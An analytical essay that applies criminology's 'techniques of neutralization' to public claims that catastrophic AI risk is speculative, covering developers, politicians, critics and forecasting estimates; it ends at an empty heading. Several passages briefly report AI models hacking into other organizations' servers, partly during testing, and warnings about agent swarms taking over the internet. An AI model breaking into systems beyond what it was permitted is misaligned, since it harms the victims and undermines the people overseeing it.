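# Denial of injury when AI harms are probabilistic, future and unattributable

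## What denial of injury and denial of the victim mean

Denial of injury and denial of the victim are two of what criminologists call techniques of neutralization, which are justifications that let people break a norm they accept without feeling bound by it in that case. Someone who denies the injury thinks the act does no real harm, while someone who denies the victim thinks the victim deserved it or isn't a real victim, being absent, unknown or abstract. The terms come from 1950s research on juvenile delinquency, and researchers have since found similar justifications among soldiers, smokers and company managers.

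Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People who doubt that this risk deserves much weight often call it "speculative", "hypothetical" or "not yet realized". These words may accurately describe thin evidence. An AI developer may also use them as an excuse, as a car thief might say "I didn't really hurt anybody", and the same remark could be both accurate and an excuse. Applying the original theory here requires care because criminologists developed it for cases in which something was visibly broken or missing.

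### Breaking a rule one believes in

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, the sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that delinquents' behavior did not fit a leading explanation of the 1950s, which held that they belonged to a subculture whose values were the reverse of respectable ones, so that a boy who steals a car thinks stealing is right. Many delinquents feel guilt or shame when arrested, whereas someone who believed in a rival code would feel indignant or martyred. They often admire honest people. They have rules about whom they may rob (not friends, for instance), which would be odd if they thought stealing was right. And they grow up depending on adults who mostly tell them that crime is wrong, even in families that commit crimes. Sykes and Matza conceded that much of the evidence about guilt was clinical or impressionistic.

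That left them to explain why people break laws they believe in. They start by observing that norms are rarely absolute. The rule against killing does not protect an enemy soldier in combat, but it does protect him once he is captured. Criminal law also has exceptions, such as self-defense, necessity and insanity. On their account, the delinquent adds exceptions that he finds valid and the courts do not. He still thinks stealing is wrong, but he thinks his own case is an exception.

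Most people think of such justifications as excuses that come after the act and protect the offender from blame. Sykes and Matza proposed that they can also come before the act and make it possible, by deflecting the disapproval that would otherwise have stopped the offender. Researchers still dispute whether neutralizations cause acts or only follow them.

They sorted the justifications into five types:

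- Denial of responsibility: it was an accident, or forces beyond my control pushed me into it.
- Denial of injury: nobody really got hurt.
- Denial of the victim: they had it coming, or there was nobody there to hurt.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the people who object are hypocrites, or act from spite.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: I owed it to my friends, and that mattered more than the law.

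### Denial of injury

People who use denial of injury accept the physical facts of what they did but dispute that it hurt anyone, whereas those who use denial of responsibility dispute their own connection to the act. In Sykes and Matza's examples, a vandal calls the damage "mischief" and adds that the owner can afford it, so the damage is real but the loss does not count. A car thief says he was "borrowing" the car, which recasts the theft as a temporary inconvenience. Gang members describe a fight as a duel between willing parties, which makes the wounds nobody else's business.

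Sykes and Matza describe the delinquent as feeling, "in a hazy fashion", that his actions do no great harm, rather than reasoning his way to that conclusion. A neutralization can therefore be little more than a habitual way of describing what one does, which makes it hard to detect in an interview.

They also allowed that the denial is sometimes right, as when society agrees with the delinquent about truancy and pranks. In discussing denial of responsibility, they said they were concerned with its function, not its validity. The same distinction applies here, because a true statement can neutralize a norm just as a false one can. Evidence that the word "speculative" helps developers set a norm aside would therefore not show that the risk is large. The word could also have that effect even if the evidence of risk is thin.

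*A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2019), a later and much larger catalogue than Sykes and Matza's, sorts 1,251 examples from the academic and professional literature into four groups: distorting the facts, arguing the norm away, blaming the circumstances, and pleading a personal failing such as ignorance or weakness. Distorting the facts includes denying the consequences of an act. It also includes insisting that something is true only once someone has proved it, which Sykes and Matza had not singled out. For example, smokers in a 1974 study said there was no real proof of the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. Calling a danger "speculative" seems closer to this demand for proof than to calling vandalism "mischief".

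However, Kaptein and van Helvoort kept only statements that people had used to justify or excuse deviant behavior. Careful scientists also often ask for more proof, and the wording of a request does not show whether it is a neutralization or an honest doubt. To check the scheme, nine academics and practitioners sorted 30 of the examples into its 60 fine-grained categories, and their choices matched the researchers' 85% of the time. That is decent agreement about which neutralization a statement is, but it is little evidence that people can tell a neutralization from an honest doubt, which is the harder problem in the AI case.

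### Denial of the victim

In denial of the victim, the speaker may admit both the act and the injury. In one version, the delinquent casts himself as an avenger punishing an unfair teacher or a crooked shopkeeper. Sykes and Matza also include attacks on minorities who had supposedly gotten "out of place". The idea of a deserving victim has little bearing on catastrophic AI risk, since hardly anybody thinks all of humanity deserves to be harmed.

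The other version of denial of the victim doesn't require the offender to accuse the victim of anything. When the victim is "physically absent, unknown, or a vague abstraction", as often happens in crimes against property, the offender is less aware that a victim exists. Sykes and Matza briefly suggested that a norm must be activated before it guides behavior, and that awareness of a victim may help activate it. Without that awareness, conscience may not come into play. "Denial" is a rather strong word for this, because the offender may never think about a victim at all, let alone deny that there is one.

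Kaptein and van Helvoort give a starker example from research on war, where soldiers can believe they harm no one when they do not see the faces and bodies of the people they kill. They connect this belief with an error the philosopher Derek Parfit described, which is to ignore small chances and imperceptible effects. Similarly, nobody can see the people a future AI system might kill or say which of them would die.

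### The speaker has to share the norm

Neutralization requires that the speaker accepts a norm and has some sense that it covers what they are doing. For AI, the norm would be something like not putting other people's lives at serious risk without a very good reason, which nearly everyone accepts. But an engineer who has examined the arguments for catastrophe and sincerely concluded that there is no danger has nothing to neutralize, because they don't think the norm covers their work. The engineer may be badly wrong about the danger, but that is a different failing from neutralization.

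Sincerity is an awkward test because the delinquent in the 1957 theory also half believes what he tells himself, and Kaptein and van Helvoort treat self-deception as part of how neutralization works. He differs from the engineer in what his belief rests on, and in whether he would still hold it if he had nothing to gain from the act. Outsiders can rarely observe either. Sykes and Matza relied on indirect signs such as guilt, respect for people who abstain, and suspiciously convenient limits on who counts as a victim. By analogy, one might look for developers who are uneasy about their work, or who dismiss uncertain dangers while counting on equally uncertain benefits.

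Some of the most important people in AI plainly believe there is some danger. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeatedly spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023. They could not flatly deny injury without contradicting themselves.

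Häggström suggests four reasons why such leaders carry on anyway: someone else would build the technology if they did not, humanity is better off if their company gets there first, their company can handle the problem, and the market rewards them. He does not use neutralization theory, but in its terms "someone else would do it" resembles a denial of responsibility, and "better us than them" resembles an appeal to higher loyalties. "We can handle it" comes closest to a denial of injury, since the speaker admits the danger in general but denies it for their own firm. Kaptein and van Helvoort list an inflated sense of control among the ways of denying facts. So even if the theory does fit AI developers, denial of injury and denial of the victim are probably only part of how they justify their work, and may fit people who play the danger down better than people who publicize it.

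### From a stolen car to a risk

A drunk driving example shows what changes when the theory is applied to a risk instead of a theft. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a woman named Beth who drinks too much, drives home and narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Beth's drive is a risk imposition, an act that raises other people's chance of being harmed. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls a risk pure if it does not result in harm. A stricter sense, more useful here, also requires that the person exposed never learns of the risk, because fear or distress would itself be a bad effect. Beth's drive is a pure risk in both senses.

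Beth can deny the injury twice. Before driving home drunk, she can tell herself that the roads are empty and she will be fine. The next morning she can say that nobody got hurt, and this time she will be correct. Philosophers call a judgment made before anyone knows the outcome *ex ante*, and one made afterwards *ex post*. For a car thief, the two come at almost the same time. The car is gone the moment he drives off, and anyone can check his claim that he only borrowed it against the empty parking space. Beth's first denial comes before there is any outcome to check it against. If she never has an accident, nothing will ever contradict it, and she could feel vindicated every time she drives home drunk.

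The phrase "there is no injury" is therefore ambiguous when the subject is a risk. It can mean that nobody has suffered harm so far, or that there is no real chance that anybody will. The first claim is often true, but a person can break a norm against endangering people without harming anyone. The second would show that nobody had broken the norm, but it needs evidence. Denial of injury, applied to a risk, would consist largely in treating the first claim as if it proved the second.

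The slide is tempting because a run of safe outcomes is some evidence that a risk is small. *The Psychology of Building Harmful Things* (2026), an essay on moral disengagement in technology companies, retells a case from the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan. NASA engineers had known for years that the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters failed in the cold, but each successful launch counted as a sign that the problem was manageable. The night before the shuttle Challenger flew in 1986, engineers advised against launching. Managers overruled them, asking for proof that the launch was dangerous when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. All seven astronauts died. The decision is easy to judge now because the injury occurred, but if Challenger had landed safely, the same decision would have counted as one more reason for confidence.

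Risk also makes the two denials harder to separate. A stolen car has an owner, even if the thief never thinks about the owner. When Beth picks up her keys, her potential victim is whoever will be on the sidewalk, and nobody can yet know it will be Adam. While an injury is only possible, it has no identifiable victim, so someone who doubts the injury has usually stopped considering the victim as well.

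Releasing a dangerous AI system would impose a risk, as Beth's drive did, but on everyone. Two differences affect how the theory applies. First, accident records give a fair idea of how dangerous drunk driving is, whereas Häggström notes that no reliable probabilities exist for the release of a new AI model. It is therefore more reasonable to call the harm "speculative" for AI than for drunk driving, but also harder to show when someone is using the word self-servingly. Second, human extinction would leave nobody to make the ex post judgment, so anyone testing a denial about that outcome has to do it ex ante.

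### Research on AI developers

No published study appears to have applied denial of injury or denial of the victim to the people who build advanced AI. Neutralization theory began with delinquents and has since been applied much more widely. Maher, Neumann and Lykke, for example, studied the techniques that corporations use when they respond to allegations. In research on AI, the theory has mostly been applied to users and to the models themselves. *It's OK Because* (2026) catalogues rationalizations from interviews with 20 students, including the claim that AI-generated text has no morally relevant victim because it harms no human directly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether the justifications that language models give for taking shortcuts match the categories criminologists use for human offenders.

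The closest research on developers is in medicine. For *Not in my AI* (2022), Nichol, Halley and colleagues interviewed 40 people in the United States who built predictive software for health care. They drew on moral disengagement, a related theory by the psychologist Albert Bandura about how people switch off their own moral standards. The interviewers did not ask directly about responsibility, but some developers volunteered remarks that distanced them from possible harms. The researchers sorted these remarks into eight kinds. In the kind that gave the paper its title, developers recognized a harm but considered it irrelevant to their own product. Others said that current medical practice was worse. The developers who spoke of their own responsibility for harms to patients were almost entirely a different group.

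These remarks roughly fit the theory's predictions, particularly "not in my AI". But the harms were things like bias, lost privacy and inaccurate predictions, which are far less severe than catastrophe, and Nichol and colleagues expressly declined to claim that any psychological mechanism was at work in their interviewees. *This is Just a Prototype*, an interview study of software developers, comes a little closer to "not yet realized". The developers voiced ethical concerns but felt that these were not relevant during development, and went on working as before. Neither study shows that such remarks freed anyone to do something they would otherwise have refused. Treating "speculative" as a denial of injury in the AI case is an inference from criminology that nobody has yet tested on the people it is about.

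## What people claim when they call AI catastrophe speculative

Someone who calls catastrophic AI risk "speculative" might mean that the chance is tiny, that nobody can know the chance, that nothing of the kind has happened yet, or that nobody in particular would be hurt. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest. It matters which one they mean, because evidence against one often doesn't refute the others. In public debate from 2024 to 2026, politicians and executives often made these claims in other words, calling the danger a "hoax" or "overblown", or asking that risks be "demonstrable".

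### The chance is tiny

President Trump has said bluntly that an AI catastrophe won't happen. In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for slower development, he complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026). The next day he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story.

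Taken literally, saying that AI catastrophe "won't happen" means its chance is zero. Calling it a "hoax" also accuses somebody of making the danger up. That accusation needs separate evidence about motives, because a person who puts the chance at one in a million can still believe that people with higher estimates are honest.

Others made weaker versions of the claim. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown, which allows that they are real but smaller than the loudest warnings suggest. Vice President JD Vance said at the end of September that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, the computer network that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Prokerala's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* reports that he dismissed that fear but warned that the most powerful models already pose serious cybersecurity risks. Vance was rejecting one route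 to catastrophe, the one with killer robots and captured nuclear weapons. Other routes, such as someone using AI to design a disease, don't require anything like Skynet.

Anyone who thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is too small to matter should be able to say roughly how small it is, not just that catastrophe won't happen. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-ten chance amounts to 800 million. Philosophers disagree about whether to multiply like this when probabilities are very small, but judging whether the chance is small enough to ignore still requires a rough estimate.

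### Nobody can know the chance

In another Associated Press story from the same week, ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the reporter asked how reasonable it is to fear an AI cataclysm and answered, "No one knows."

People often conflate the claim that nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe with the claim that the chance is tiny. The two conflict, because calling the chance tiny implies knowing something about it. If nobody knows, then Trump doesn't know that a catastrophe won't happen, and anyone who puts the chance at 10% doesn't know that the figure is right. Ignorance isn't reassuring either, just as a passenger wouldn't feel better about a flight after hearing that nobody knows whether the landing gear works.

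The 2024 fight over a California bill, SB 1047, shows how a demand for evidence can accompany real concern. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed it in September. In his veto message, he wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", though he never called catastrophe speculative. He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety" and contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

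Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, so those phrases alone could make him seem more skeptical than he was. His main objection was that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, because he thought smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that it put strict requirements on even the most basic uses of a large model and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

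Newsom's standard of "demonstrable" risk is consistent with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe only if developers can demonstrate a risk before it causes harm, by testing what a model can do. Researchers could in principle supply such evidence. His call for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities suggests he meant "demonstrable" in this sense. Whether the available evidence meets that standard is a separate question.

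### Nothing has happened yet

People who call AI catastrophe "hypothetical" often mean only that it hasn't happened yet. In a July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described AI catastrophes as still hypothetical. It asked legislators to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they actually caused, instead of prescribing how to prevent them. The legislature then narrowed the bill, and in August Anthropic told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill on different grounds, mainly that it would slow innovation and that national security was a federal matter.

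Anthropic's first letter fits poorly with a simple theory of denial, because the company had warned about catastrophe since its founding and didn't claim in the letter that the danger was small. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should wait for results before punishing anyone. That argument is respectable for most products but much weaker for a harm that could leave no courts, or nobody to sue.

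The claim had also become less accurate by 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and called the intrusion a "significant security incident". Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers, according to ABC7 Los Angeles, pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so those incidents are not clear examples of AI escaping control.

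Whether "nothing has happened" is true therefore depends on what the speaker means. No AI system has caused mass death. But AI systems have broken into other companies' computers without anyone asking them to, a danger that was still hypothetical when Newsom vetoed the bill. Someone who responds to each incident by repeating the claim about a larger event that hasn't occurred is using it much as the NASA managers used earlier shuttle launches.

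### Nobody in particular would be hurt

It is hard to find a public figure who says this outright, perhaps because it sounds callous. Speakers more often leave the victims out. When Vance answered the September warnings, he granted that any technology has risks but said, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything", according to PBS News' *Vance says Americans should not be scared of AI* (2026). The harm he addressed in that sentence was Americans' fear, and he left out the possibility that they might die.

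The remark resembles the milder kind of denial of the victim that Sykes and Matza described, in which the offender doesn't have the victim in mind. It would be unfair to read much into one remark to reporters, though, and a vice president may reasonably want to prevent panic. People who warn about AI seem to sense that the victim is missing and try to point to one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", when he could have written about risks to humanity in general.

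### People who grant the danger and keep working

Unlike the speakers so far, some people inside AI companies emphasize the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. He added that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The article's subheading compared his figure with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs.

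Coxon trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. When he left, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) also quotes his warning that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

A few days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and called this unacceptable. He explained that "pacing" meant going more slowly than companies otherwise could, not stopping.

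None of them called the danger speculative, so any excuse at work in their companies has to lie elsewhere.

### Cohen's three forms of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen offers a way to describe that case. In *States of Denial* (2001), he examined how governments and ordinary people avoid facing atrocities, and he drew partly on Sykes and Matza. He separated three forms of denial:

- Literal denial: it didn't happen, or it isn't true.
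- Interpretive denial: something happened, but it isn't what you call it. A government that admits to "moderate physical pressure" but not to torture is doing this.
- Implicatory denial: the facts and their usual meaning are right, but nothing follows about what I should feel or do.

Trump's use of "hoax" has the form of a literal denial. Vance's remark that any technology has risks is closer to interpretive denial, since he treats the possible loss of human control as the same kind of risk as those of cars or electricity. In an earlier speech in Paris, he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, saying that both are dangerous in the wrong hands and wonderful tools in the right ones. A sword has no aims of its own, so the comparison leaves out the kind of danger Altman described, in which no person controls the AI.

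Cohen was writing mostly about events that had already happened and had left bodies and witnesses. Calling a statement about the future a "denial" assumes that the warning it rejects is correct. His terms can describe the form of a statement about AI, but they can't show that the speaker is avoiding a truth. Trump may just be making a forecast, good or bad.

The label of implicatory denial is too easy to apply to the insiders, though it at first seems to fit them best. They accept a serious chance of disaster while their companies go on building the technology that might cause it. But Hubinger works on safety, and if he believes his work lowers the risk, staying is how he acts on his estimate. Amodei concluded from his worries that the industry should slow down, and Coxon came to the more drastic conclusion and left.

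A better test is to ask what a person or company would do differently if they thought the chance of catastrophe was a thousand times smaller. Coxon would presumably still have a job at Anthropic, and Amodei would have had little reason to write his essay. If a company would train the same models on the same schedule either way, then its admission of the danger doesn't affect what it does, and implicatory denial is a fair description. Outsiders can't run this test directly, but they can check whether a company's release dates and safety spending change with its stated estimates over several years.

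Even when the admission changes something, it may not change enough. Amodei asked for slower development, whereas Coxon thought his former employers should not be racing at all. Both accept that a grave danger limits what companies may do, but they disagree about how strict those limits are. This is an ordinary moral disagreement, and Cohen's categories cannot settle it.

Skeptics also point to the gap between what insiders say and what they do. Vance told AI companies that if they are building Frankenstein, they should stop, according to the Greek news report *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (Skai.gr, 2026). He appears to accept the norm against endangering everyone, and he used it against the people who sounded the alarm. He also found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suspected "a Trojan horse". Trump asked when the leaders of an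 industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

The reasoning seems to be that people who really believed in the danger would stop building AI, so those who continue must want something else. But a company may also continue because it expects its rivals to carry on without it. Altman gave a version of this explanation when he said that companies needed the government's help with international coordination. The explanation may itself be a neutralization, of the "someone else would do it" kind. Either way, the fact that insiders keep working is poor evidence of what they believe, and even weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

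### How McKie classified climate statements

Labeling selected quotations is easy to do badly, but research on climate change offers a more careful method. In *Climate Change Counter Movement Neutralization Techniques*, McKie (2018) applied Sykes and Matza's five types of neutralization to organizations that oppose action on climate change. She identified 465 of these organizations in 53 countries, including 330 in the United States, and coded 805 of their statements. Where she could, she took one statement from when an organization first appeared and another from 2015 or its last year of operation, to see whether the arguments changed.

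McKie adapted each technique to the subject. She split denial of injury into "no significant harm" and "there may be benefits", and denial of the victim into "there are no victims" and "the victims deserve it". While coding, she added another technique, justification by comparison, for claims that other problems or other countries matter more.

| Technique | What it means for climate change | Early statements | Late statements | Total |
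| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condemning the condemners | Scientists, media, politicians or environmentalists distort the research | 251 | 266 | 517 |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Economic progress matters more | 230 | 153 | 383 |
| Denial of responsibility | The climate is changing, but humans are not the cause | 88 | 119 | 207 |
| Denial of injury | Human action does no significant harm | 94 | 83 | 177 |
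| Denial of injury | There may be benefits | 49 | 54 | 103 |
| Denial of the victim | There are no victims | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Justification by comparison | Other problems or countries come first | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Denial of the victim | The victims deserve it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

McKie reports a total of 1,435 techniques, which seems to leave out the 31 comparisons. (She gives 178 for "no significant harm" in her text, one more than in her table.) Denials of injury and of the victim together make up less than a quarter of the total. Attacks on the critics make up more than a third, and 79% of the organizations that used this technique early on used it again later. No organization argued that the victims deserved the harm.

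The coding was only moderately reliable. McKie and a colleague first coded ten statements and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, which McKie described as near the bottom of what can produce reliable results. Alpha measures how far coders agree beyond chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Ten undergraduates studying neutralization then reached 0.83, and McKie averaged the two scores to 0.75. The average doesn't mean much, since the two groups differed in size and background.

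Some of the categories also mix kinds of denial that should be separate. Her examples of "no victims" are claims that satellites "show no warming whatsoever" and that there has been no global warming for 18 years. Those claims deny the warming itself and only imply that there are no victims. One example of "no significant harm" is the claim that humanity's share of carbon dioxide emissions is small, which sounds more like a denial of responsibility. The count of 49 is therefore an unreliable measure of how often these organizations denied that anyone would suffer.

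A larger problem is that McKie did not try to find out whether anyone at these organizations felt bound by a norm against harming the climate, which neutralization requires. She coded public messages and argues that they make inaction easier, whatever their writers believe. That claim is about persuasion, and it could be true even if every writer was sincere, or if every writer was a cynic who felt no guilt.

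### Trying the categories on AI

Some of the September 2026 statements fit McKie's scheme well. Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. His adviser David Sacks has referred to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). These remarks and Vance's "Trojan horse" are clear cases of condemning the condemners. Trump's claim that only China is happy about the campaign against AI is an appeal to higher loyalties, and so is his stated wish to keep the United States ahead (CP24, *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). Vance's sword comparison, in which he described an "incredible" tool for liberty and prosperity in the right hands, belongs under benefits, although he also acknowledged the danger.

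The two types that fit most easily are also the two McKie found most often. A few prominent quotations can't show how common a technique is among people who talk about AI, but the match is a reason to doubt that denial of injury is the main technique in public argument. Attacking a critic may be easier than arguing about probabilities. Trump suggested that the people calling for guardrails on AI had also warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax.

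McKie's categories are a worse fit for the claims most closely tied to the word "speculative". She has no category for "this won't happen", because she was studying a process already under way. A coder would probably put Trump's remark under "no victims", next to the denials of warming, though it is a prediction. She also has no category for "nobody knows", and she put the 1998 statement that there is "no proof" of human influence on temperature under denial of responsibility. Kaptein and van Helvoort's "demand for proof" category would fit that statement better, and it would also fit much of what people say about AI.

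Newsom's veto message shows a different weakness in coding techniques as present or absent. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good, which a coder would record as an appeal to higher loyalties. But anyone who weighs harms against benefits will sometimes mention the benefits, and Newsom also wrote that California must adopt safety protocols and impose severe consequences on bad actors. Coding him as a neutralizer would mistake a disagreement about means for an excuse.

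Hubinger, Coxon and Amodei mostly fall outside the scheme because they don't minimize anything. McKie's sample would have included few people like them, since it covered only organizations on one side of the climate debate. A study of AI would need a wider sample that includes academics with no financial stake in the technology. If they say "speculative" as often as developers do, the word is a poor sign of neutralization. The study should also follow the same speakers over time, as McKie did, to see whether they drop a claim when events contradict it.

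The labels also mean something different when applied to AI. McKie could check statements against a strong scientific consensus and describe many of them as false. Experts on AI disagree widely about catastrophe, so a coder has no such standard.

### The charge that catastrophe talk ignores present victims

Critics make a similar accusation against people who take catastrophic risk seriously, saying that they deny the victim by worrying about imaginary future people while real people suffer now.

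Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave perhaps the best statement of the view that AI catastrophe is speculative in March 2023. They had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential critique of language models, and were replying to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers of future machines and ignored harms that companies were already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They insisted that people and companies do these things, and that talk of powerful digital minds makes it easier to forget who is responsible.

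People who make this argument say that the more the public hears about extinction, the less it will care about biased software or lost jobs. They also say that if people blame a future machine, the company that builds today's products can look like a worried bystander, which in Sykes and Matza's terms is a denial of responsibility.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants still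 worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry. But the evidence is narrower than the title might suggest. The experiments had people read a few headlines, which is not like years of news coverage, and they measured the opinions of ordinary people. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so a hearing or a dollar that goes to extinction risk may well come at the expense of something else, even if nobody's concern has changed.

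California in 2024 offers a small piece of evidence against the claim that debate about AI catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. SB 1047 attracted enormous attention, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. In the month before the veto, he signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he regarded as known. He named deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and disruption at work among the current risks that legislators had addressed. This is only one governor in one year, and it can't show how many other bills legislators would have written with the time they spent on SB 1047.

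Hoes and Gilardi did not test the part of the charge about blame, which may be the stronger half. But in 2026 it became harder to contrast present victims with future ones. Hugging Face was a real victim of an attack by OpenAI's models, and its servers had to be secured. Amodei cited the same attack as a reason to expect something far worse. Vance complained that public discussion had become detached from AI's more immediate risks, and gave cybersecurity as an example.

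## When "speculative" is a fair description of the evidence

Some people who call AI catastrophe speculative have examined the evidence closely and found it thin. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) gave perhaps the most careful version of this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough for governments to act on the number, which could be true even if the danger is grave. They didn't argue that catastrophe is impossible, or even that its chance is tiny.

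### Why the estimates may be guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So an official who restricts the release of AI models because of a 10% chance of extinction should be able to explain where that number came from. They think it could come from past cases, a theory, or somebody's judgment.

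Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. The choice of records might change the answer by 20%, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Forecasters can also apply the method to events that have never happened. No country had left the euro by 2015, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit to other failed negotiations or to countries that had left treaties. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

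A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how impacts become rarer as they get bigger. They can therefore estimate how often a huge one should occur. There is no comparable theory for AI risk. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a brain. Even if that assumption were right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control such an AI.

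Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is the chance of a hazard, times what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. He similarly complains that people who warn about AI are clear about the exposure (everyone) but vague about the other two terms. If AI kills people by helping someone design a virus, the immediate hazard is the virus, and whether any virus could kill everyone is a question for other sciences. He adds that if such a virus is feasible, somebody may eventually make one without AI, so governments should invest in public health anyway.

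That last step is weaker than it seems, because a delay of some years would give people time to prepare, and cheaper tools would let more people try. But splitting the risk into parts is useful because virologists can study some of them now, even if nobody can estimate the total. Benthall himself favors regulating AI.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

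| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of a fairly worried expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Few experts or superforecasters changed their minds, even with money at stake.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI, and they argue that a good record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate rare risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true chance of an event with one who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates every smaller chance, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes one in a hundred. But if true chances range evenly from 0 to 1, only one question in a hundred has a chance below 1%, and even there the two forecasters'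 scores barely differ. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will answer.

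They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should ignore the numbers and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

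Their more recent writing is less about probabilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which is itself a choice of reference class. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they thought that people and organizations would set the pace of its effects on society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure how close it is. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They don't regard AI risk as imaginary, since they also want a broad set of defenses, above all a society better able to withstand shocks.

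### Uncertainty cuts both ways

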